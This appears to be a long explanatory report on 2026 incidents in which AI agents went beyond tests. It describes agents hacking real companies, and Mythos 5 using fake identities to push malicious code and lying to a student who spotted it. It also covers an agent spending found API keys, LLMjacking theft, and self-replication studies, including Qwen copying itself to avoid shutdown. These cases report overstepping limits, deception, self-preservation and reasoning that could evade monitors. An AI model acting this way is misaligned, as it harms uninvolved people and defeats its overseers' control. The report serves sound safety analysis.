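In September, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government service. This is probably the "Medicare breach" in Willison's log (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme). OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in October that the company had since added monitoring so that staff can intervene immediately and stop training if a model goes online in ways it should not. His answer suggests that the model was in training at the time, not in use by a customer.

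Other cases also came out of training. Researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents reported that some had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software, in May. Agents apparently working on web research tasks had also spent weeks trading messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, hundreds of thousands of data queries and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Much of this was more a nuisance than a serious break-in, but it shows that agents used other people's services without permission even when they had not been given a hacking exercise.

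### Faulty tests or dangerous conduct

| Incident | Setting | Safeguards | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hacking test in OpenAI's own sandbox | Network controls, which agents broke through. Filters and reasoning monitors off. | Entry to Hugging Face's production systems, theft of code and credentials, use of strangers' accounts |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests in Irregular's environment | Internet open by mistake. Filters off. | Entry to three organisations, theft of credentials, malicious code on 15 systems |
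| Meta | Hacking test in Irregular's environment | Internet open by mistake | Entry to one company, reportedly with changes to its systems |
| Moonshot | Outside researchers' hacking test | A sandbox, which the model got out of | None reported |
| Fitness class | Ordinary errand | The gym's booking limits, which the agent got around | A lost place on a waiting list |
| Australian government service | Apparently training at OpenAI | Monitoring that OpenAI has since strengthened | Unauthorised access |

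Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It has a decent case, because Claude's instructions were to break into things and wrongly stated that nothing it could reach was real. One testing company's environments also account for the break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so The Next Web sees a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than separate model failures. On this view, the remedy is to check the network before starting the test and watch the logs.

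This explanation fits the OpenAI case much less well. OpenAI's package server was a weak point, but nobody had left internet access open by mistake. The agents broke through controls that were working as designed, and many knew that Hugging Face was a real company with no part in the test. "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope," one wrote in its reasoning. A few agents in the same setting, with the same filters off, read the same message board and refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". So the setting did not force the agents to attack, although more than 90% of the agents that regularly used the board joined the attack.

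OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned and calls the incident a "warning shot". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the points in favour of seeing it as a botched test, including the disabled guardrails and possible mistakes in OpenAI's set-up. It still argues that anyone who treats the incident as something less than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point.

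Even a botched test would not excuse the company. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and whose author was convicted under that law. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, similarly questioned Meta in a letter about its sandboxing and how it decides to lower a model's guardrails for a test.

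A faulty test can explain how most of these agents reached a real company, but the false briefing explains little of what an agent does once it realises that its target is real. That later behaviour is therefore probably the best evidence about its conduct. Google says that Gemini stopped. Anthropic's newest model also stopped, while Opus 4.7 and most of OpenAI's agents carried on. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it saw the problem but then reasoned itself out of that conclusion. Anthropic finds it encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but admits that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

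Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI says that its review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Both claims are plausible, but each company is assessing its own system after the incident. These protections are also of little use against an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

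## Social engineering by agents

Agents got into Hugging Face and other companies through software flaws and exposed credentials. Some access can't be gained in either way, because a person has to approve it first. A volunteer who maintains free software decides whether to accept a stranger's change, an administrator decides who gets an account, and a help desk decides whether a caller who has lost a password is really the customer.

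Each of these decisions gives an agent a different kind of access. Approved code runs wherever people install the software, so one approval can give the agent access to many machines. A new account has only the permissions the administrator grants, but it looks legitimate from the first day. A reset or shared credential lets the agent impersonate the credential's owner.

Suppose the web shop's agent has finished its repair, but only a manager can approve putting it on the live site, and she is on holiday. The agent could report that it is stuck, or it could ask a colleague who has the same authority. An honest request takes little effort and is often the right thing to do. A lie helps only if the truth would probably get a refusal, for instance because the agent isn't entitled to the access or wants it for something the colleague would never allow. An agent that is already using unauthorised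 means is often in that position, since it can't explain what it is doing without giving itself away. Training that scores only results would reward a lie that works as much as an honest request that works.

### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known early case comes from tests that ARC Evals, now called METR, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI published an excerpt in which the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and the excerpt attracted a lot of attention. ARC Evals' fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much the testers helped the model.

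The testers chose the plan. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and that it should hire a person to open an account for it at a captcha-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described the screen in text, and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

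The model described the job accurately and offered $20, and the worker opened the account. But logging in required another captcha. The model proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve captchas. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle. He then asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it did so. The worker solved a second puzzle, but the answer arrived too late to work, and the researcher ended the test.

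The model came up with the lie itself, but the lie only got it one more solved puzzle. It gained no access, since the worker had already created the account in response to an honest description of the job. The test is decent evidence that a 2023 model would lie to a stranger to keep a task going, but weak evidence that the model could have run a deception by itself, because the testers supplied the plan, the false name, the money and the idea of going back to the worker.

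### The AI Security Institute's July runs

Three years later, an agent at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deceived people without any such help. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. One was already in use and the other was new. Each agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, according to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all. In ten of them, an agent took action on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions:

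| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about one in five Mythos 5 runs. AISI says most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so they were far from independent. The nine runs were not entirely separate either, because some agents left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them.

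The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional network, and chance matches led it to a real open-source project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, reports that the agent expected software inside the simulated network to update itself from this project, so it could get in by corrupting the project. The agent was mistaken, and a successful attack would have endangered the project's real users without bringing the agent closer to its flag.

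The agent proposed a change that contained harmful code. It then used invented identities to press the project's volunteer maintainer, in public and in direct messages, to accept the change. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to improve his CV, spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied from two accounts, arguing in detail that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly, and that he thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me." He turned to Anthropic's Claude chatbot to confirm his suspicions and stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the change on security grounds.

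After the warning, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered coming back under another identity. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

As far as AISI could tell, the agent gained almost nothing from the deception, though AISI could not determine whether the maintainers had opened the messages. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it inside a container, which briefly gave the agent control of that container but no credentials. In a different run, harmful code from Mythos 5 executed in at least 53 containers that GitHub uses for automated checks. That attack needed no human approval, and AISI found no sign that it had spread into GitHub's own systems.

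After GitHub suspended an account that several agents had been sharing, Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension while posing as a human. A provider that closes an agent's account may therefore have to handle an appeal from the agent itself. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another company's agent had left exposed, and it attempted account recovery. OpenAI does not describe either of its model's actions as deceiving a person, so the evidence about social engineering from this incident comes almost entirely from Mythos 5.

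Mythos 5 also planted instructions for the AI coding tools that some developers use to read incoming material. If a maintainer leaves the checking to such a tool, an agent can try to manipulate the decision directly. These tools can still help with defense, as Demir used one to help him catch the attack. Examining the code exposed the attack, and this check works even if the person vouching for the code is lying or doesn't exist.

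### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. The developers' classifiers were off, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch these runs live. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and put several other systems out of bounds, but it did not say what they could or couldn't do on the open internet. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* lists this omission among five possible factors in AISI's technical report. AISI had not forbidden social engineering either, and says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

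Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the task had no permitted solution. According to Gooding, this happened in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, which fits the link between impossible tasks and cheating. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so correcting the prompts would probably have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

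Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Schneier (2026) read the prompt, which AISI published, and discusses the models' behavior in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. In his view, they broke no rules but found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish too literally.

He has a point about the wording, but this reading relies too much on the prompt. A human security tester whose contract lists the networks to attack does not assume permission to send malware to anyone else. If agents need a written ban on each harmful act, their operators will always forget one.

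The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also holds people responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. This explains why the agents were attacking things, but not why Mythos 5 went beyond the test so much more often than the others. Some of the other models may have lacked the skill, but that is unlikely for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month. Perhaps chance and an uneven spread of the faulty prompts account for some of the gap.

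Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same events. He says AI companies still can't stop their models behaving like this, despite having "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, suggests that models learn separate habits for different kinds of task, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. In his view, a hacking exercise resembles training tasks that reward only completion, so the model pursues the flag single-mindedly and does not apply the caution it learned elsewhere. If he is right, AISI's runs overstate how often the same model would deceive people in ordinary office work, and a model's good conduct in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do on a long technical job.

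### Whether the agent knew the people were real

The range was fictional, so Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This is probably the most important caveat, because lying to a fictional character is much less serious than lying to a real person.

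AISI investigated the question over the following months. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran models in it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

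The people in the rebuilt test really were simulated, so the model had reached a true conclusion, though for bad reasons, and that might be excusable. But when researchers asked it directly, the model said the harm would be real. This is harder to explain away, although its answer may not reflect what it was taking into account while it worked.

The belief that everything is a simulation is also suspiciously convenient. Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion before, in Anthropic's own tests, when it published a malicious package on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might find only a description of a harmless exercise and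 raise no alert.

In a separate analysis (AISI, 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had shown severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic had judged the break-ins during its own tests less harshly, attributing them mainly to operational failure. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because training has improved or because the models could tell they were in a test. If the models could tell, their good results offer little reassurance to a real maintainer.

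Even with these caveats, a model chose to deceive a real person without anyone suggesting it, and kept up the deception for more than a day. Open internet access and the lack of classifiers made this possible, but they did not prompt the model to lie. The doubt about what the model knew affects how much to blame its training, but the maintainer would have received the same harmful code either way.

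The runs don't show how often a released model with its safeguards on would do this. AISI says it does not know and has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The runs are also poor evidence that agents are good at deception, since this one picked an irrelevant project and failed to fool a student. AISI nevertheless describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert.

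### What persuasion experiments measure

Mythos 5 was arguing about code, which other people could test. On matters of opinion, models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human, and rated it again. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

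In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

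These experiments did not measure how often persuasion succeeds in obtaining access. Participants risked nothing by changing an opinion and very little by giving away pennies from a bonus, whereas an employee who hands over a password may lose her job. They were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, typically for 14 minutes, but a maintainer can ignore a message and a help-desk worker can ask a colleague.

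More importantly, a request for access usually depends on facts that the person can check without debating the agent, such as who is asking, whether they are entitled to access, or what the code does. Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication and verification limit whom a persuasive system can reach. Their models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments don't measure how often an agent would decide to try.

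Some of the findings should still worry anyone who guards access. Demir began to doubt himself after receiving detailed, false explanations, which is roughly what one would expect from the experiments. An average shift of a few points is also a poor guide to how likely a particular person is to give in, and an agent that can write to hundreds of help desks may need only one of them to agree.

The models' influence on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This decline offers little reassurance about social engineering, because an agent needs to persuade an administrator only long enough to get a password.

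## Criminals who use agents to steal keys and computing power

Criminals instruct agents to steal and deceive, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face break-in stole credentials, and Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer, without being told to. Criminals also steal access to AI models to run their agents, so an API key can be both an agent's target and its means of running.

### What a stolen key is worth

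A criminal who uses a stolen key to access a capable model, rather than paying for his own account, leaves the key's owner with the bill. Researchers at the security company Symantec say the thief also stays anonymous and avoids the bans that a provider would impose for abuse (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

The bill can be ruinous for a small firm. A team of three developers in Mexico normally paid about $180 a month for AI services. In February 2026, somebody used the team's key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, mostly on two of Google's Gemini models, according to VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*. The team says it asked Google for relief and that Google has not offered to adjust the bill, Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The story comes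 from a post by one of the developers.

Larger organisations have lost more. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites findings by Google's threat researchers that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that some victims' charges reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms on both sides of the Pacific.

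A thief can also sell the access. One service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, and David reports that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. At that price, a reseller would need nearly 1,700 subscribers to take in each month what some victims lost in a day, so victims' bills probably overstate what the thieves earn. But a reseller who pays little or nothing for access can still profit. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that marketplace prices for credentials more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is growing.

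### LLMjacking

Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". The term dates from 2024, when the cloud security company Sysdig used it to describe attackers who ran hosted models with stolen cloud credentials. It now also covers people who use a model server that its owner left open to the internet.

The trade soon became organised. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, in a campaign that Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* calls it the first publicly documented campaign of its kind backed by a complete commercial operation. Three linked actors found, checked and sold the stolen access.

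Estimates of how much access is exposed are rough. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models. The count doesn't show how many have been misused, and many of the servers may run models too small to interest a criminal. VPNCentral cites a Truffle Security report on how many Google API keys are already public. If a project's key is among them, enabling Gemini for that project can let others use the key to run up charges for the owner.

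A single decoy that Symantec set up to resemble an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

Some of the thieves only want a free chatbot, but others use the stolen access for hacking. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how the security firm's decoys caught three separate operators using its models to drive hacking tools from March to May 2026. Sysdig saw something similar on 12 June, and by October stolen AI keys were powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The unpaid bill may therefore be the smaller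 part of the harm, because the victim's account is also paying for attacks on other people.

Attackers can also get computing power without a model provider's key. In April 2026, one used an exposed GitHub token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google also suspects that a group with alleged links to China ran open-weight models inside cloud environments the group had broken into, where no model provider could read its prompts.

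### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) describes an attack between April and June in which a criminal used several agents together to steal credentials. The attacker, who seems to have been after money, compromised thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours.

A person made the important choices. He broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions into a system for finding weak targets and collecting their credentials. The agents worked from written playbooks. CyberInsider reports that they managed the scans and fixed errors as they arose, and SiliconANGLE adds that they did this troubleshooting without an operator.

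The six hours began with the break-in to the first organisation and included planning and building the system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The agents themselves must have needed less time. Their traffic came from the first victim's own internet addresses, so it looked legitimate to anyone who judged it by its source.

Ordinary scripts have scanned the internet for decades, and a script would also have run without an operator. But when a script meets an error its author did not foresee, it usually stops or fails, and a person has to work out what went wrong. The agents apparently did this themselves, which probably accounts for most of the time saved. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

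Google said in the same report that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, so it evidently did not count this one. But its next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, said that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous systems of several agents. A companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes Google's AI security product. Google has a commercial reason to make the trend sound dramatic, though its investigators see far more intrusions than most outsiders do.

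### An agent that ran on strangers' models

In the summer of 2026, Symantec's decoy also received the entire prompt for a more ambitious agent, whose operators had mistaken the decoy for a working model. Symantec published its analysis on 21 October.

The operators wanted the agent to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency mining software on the machines it took over. They wanted it to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Their request included about 74 tools. A day later, someone using a different address sent a second request for the model to decode a script, which turned out to install software that mines Monero.

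In this arrangement, the owner of the exposed model pays for the planning, and the owners of the infected machines pay for the mining. Symantec's researchers stress that the stolen model "plans and drives the attack" rather than just answering questions.

The people behind the agent chose the goal, the tools and the kind of target, and decided in advance not to supervise it. They left the model to choose particular victims and the order of work. It is unclear how well this would have worked, because the decoy never ran the tools. The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions, not a count of steps taken. According to Poireault, the researchers found none of the individual techniques new, but they think combining them in one self-directed agent lets less skilled criminals run a broad campaign.

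Symantec found an explicit order to mine cryptocurrency in this case, whereas ROME tried to mine it during training without any prompt asking it to. A cloud company monitoring only its processors would have seen much the same load in both cases and would have needed the agent's instructions to tell them apart.

### How METR lost $600,000 of credits

METR's evaluation work gives it an unusual amount of access to AI models. METR (2026) confirmed on 31 August that an outsider had stolen one of its API keys in March and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

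A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to be reachable from the internet only after a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application, meaning an AI wrote it and the code was barely checked, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login check. The server was exposed for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent provided it.

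The agent had a valid key and stole nothing. It could not reliably tell that the person asking for the key was a stranger, because the login page was supposed to verify that. If a login check breaks, it should lock everyone out, including the owner, who will then notice the problem. It is also safer if the agent cannot read its own key. The software around the agent can attach the key to each request, so the agent cannot reveal it.

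METR had warnings, because the heavy use produced rate-limit errors, which a provider returns when a customer sends too many requests, and other API errors. But METR often runs very large tests, and its staff were used to seeing strange but harmless errors when working with unreleased models. Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit the limit. There was also no bill to alert anyone, and keys of this kind could not have a spending limit at the time.

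The METR theft averaged a little under $30,000 a day. The Mexican developers lost somewhat more, about $41,000 a day, but they normally spent about $6 a day, so the theft multiplied their spending nearly 7,000 times. An alert set at ten times normal use would have caught the theft from the developers almost at once but might have missed METR's entirely. A provider that looks only for sudden jumps will do worst at protecting its biggest customers, who also have the most to steal.

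After tracing the usage to the server, METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the AI company. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and monitoring for unusual use of keys. It has also worked to remove the false alarms that had led people to ignore real ones.

The theft could have been worse, because the stolen key worked only for models that anyone can buy. METR keeps its keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards behind stricter barriers, and it found no sign that the attacker reached them. Such a key would be worth more to a criminal than free credits. In May, METR learned from a tip-off that other hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They used agents heavily to look for weaknesses and also tried to trick staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services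 while it investigated, and believes that the hackers got no private data.

### Whether a person or an agent holds the key

When a request arrives with a stolen key, the provider sees a valid key and a customer's name. Even the customer may be unable to tell the unauthorized traffic from their own. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes a coding agent that ran out of its allowance and wrote a program to keep working with API keys it had found in the project's settings. The OpenAI charges alone came to about $453 in a day. The agent also used a Gemini key that served the user's live application, and the user could not tell how much of the Gemini bill came from the agent.

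The keys were the user's own, so this was unauthorised means at most, and only one person has reported it. But if the agent had found a stranger's key in the same file, the stranger's provider would at first have had no way to distinguish it from a small theft. The likely differences appear later:

| Who holds the key | Aim | Pace | After the provider revokes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reselling access | Income from subscribers | Depends on subscribers' demand, and can continue as long as the key works | Probably switches to another stolen key |
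| An agent on a criminal's orders | Whatever the orders name | Moves between steps in seconds or minutes, at any hour | Follows its orders, or stops if it was running on that key and has no spare |
| An agent stuck on an ordinary task | Enough to finish | Slows or ends with the task | May give up, tell its operator or look for another key |

The best evidence concerns how quickly attacks move. In September 2026, intruders at an American retailer first typed commands by hand, with spelling mistakes, and security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. The next day, they sent long, error-free scripts for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving to other machines. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes the commands as apparently AI-generated,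 though a person may still have been choosing each step. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that criminals' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces.

Usage volume is a worse guide to whether an agent is involved. A reseller with a few thousand subscribers can empty an account faster than one agent can, even without using agents.

The last column of the table is mostly inference, because the published cases include little about what thieves did after losing a key. Symantec's captured agent was ordered to reinfect machines it lost, so its operators at least expected defenders to respond. OpenAI's agents had a shared stock of tokens, and Mythos 5 appealed when GitHub suspended its account, so an agent without criminal orders can also persist. The provider should revoke the key in every case, but the next step differs. If the agent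 was on an ordinary task, its operator would probably want to stop it and can do so once told. A criminal already knows what his agent is doing, and warning him would only give him time to change keys.

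## Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

An agent that runs on its own copy of a model has no API key for a provider to revoke. To run this way, it has to copy itself, and since 2023 researchers have tested how well agents can do this.

Most tests split self-copying into four abilities. First, the agent has to obtain the model's weights (its parameters). This is easy for an open-weight model, but the agent would have to get a hosted model's weights from inside the company that runs it. Second, the agent needs compute to run the copy. Third, it has to install the copy so that the model answers requests on the new machine and is connected to the loop software. Fourth, it has to keep the copy running when the machine restarts or the machine's owner tries to remove the copy.

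An agent may pass a separate test of each ability and still fail at the whole job. Each test starts from a clean machine that researchers have prepared, but in a real attempt every stage starts from whatever the last one left behind. For example, an agent may take over a server that has too little memory to hold the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 took control of a target machine in all 37 runs in which it agreed to try, but left a working copy of a model there in only six.

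### METR's four simple agents

METR studied replication as part of a broader ability it calls autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) say a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, turn money or other resources into compute, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. They left out stealing the model's own weights because they wanted to know what a model could do if somebody else had leaked them.

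The team built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model, and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included setting up an open-weight model on a rented server and tricking a student who had agreed to take part into revealing a university password. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. While trying to get the student's password, one agent researched a different person with the same name. Some agents refused tasks as unethical, and the researchers overrode these refusals because they were testing ability rather than willingness.

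Each agent tried each task only once, for 48 runs in total, so luck could have changed individual results. The failures are still informative because the team chose tasks that it considered easier than real replication. An agent that can't set up a model on a server it already has is very unlikely to manage ARA. Passing all 12 tasks would have been much weaker evidence that an agent could manage it. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their results could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

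### The Fudan experiments

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 models they tested could replicate themselves. They tested replication as a single task, instructing each agent to create a running copy of itself in a new container and giving it ten trials. A trial succeeded if the model and its agent software were both running in the new container and responded to a greeting. The researchers used only open-weight models so that a copy would not depend on a provider.

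Two models succeeded in seven of ten trials. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that did better on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often. With only ten trials, though, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

The test was also easier than the announcement suggests. The instruction included the credentials for requesting the new container, which ran on the same physical server as the original. The agents already had their weights on disk, so the experiment mostly measured whether they could install a copy. A copy's reply to a greeting does not show that it could replicate itself in turn, though Pan and colleagues argue that it could.

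Pan and colleagues' more alarming findings come from extra scenarios run on a single model, Qwen2.5-72B. In one, the agent copied itself to another server after reading that an upgrade would permanently shut it down. Nobody had mentioned replication, but the agent had been instructed to keep the system operating and preserve its processes during the upgrade, and copying itself was one way to do that. In another, the researchers told the agent to prevent itself from being killed, and it found a way to restart after they killed it. They also report their main result inconsistently, giving the number of successful systems as eleven in some places and nine in others.

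### RepliBench and its rising scores

AISI went back to testing the parts separately with RepliBench, released in April 2025. It has 20 families of tasks covering the four abilities. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time just meets it if attempts are independent.

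The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining compute and money, and weaker at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and the institute thought models were still unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. Using *SOCK*, a benchmark that scores copying and persistence separately, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models losing track of earlier context.

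### Breaking in and copying in a single run

The Fudan agents received access to a machine, and RepliBench tested each task separately. Palisade Research combined the stages in more than 1,000 runs, in which agents had to break into a machine before copying a model onto it. Air and colleagues published the results in May 2026. They tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

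The prompt told the agent to take control of a particular server, obtain log-in credentials for it and get a copy of a model and its agent software running there. The researchers wrote 22 versions of the prompt, some of which presented the job as a competition or an authorised security test. They scored each run on eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted it as a success if the copied model answered requests.

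| Model | Runs refused | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 96% | 43% | 0% |
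| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 94% | 81% | 33% |

The last three columns exclude runs that the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's from 81% to 72%.

The hosted models rarely failed at the break-in. GPT-5.1 took control of the target in 77 runs but never produced a working copy. Newer models improved mostly at copying and installation, and the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 are newer than any model in the table, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

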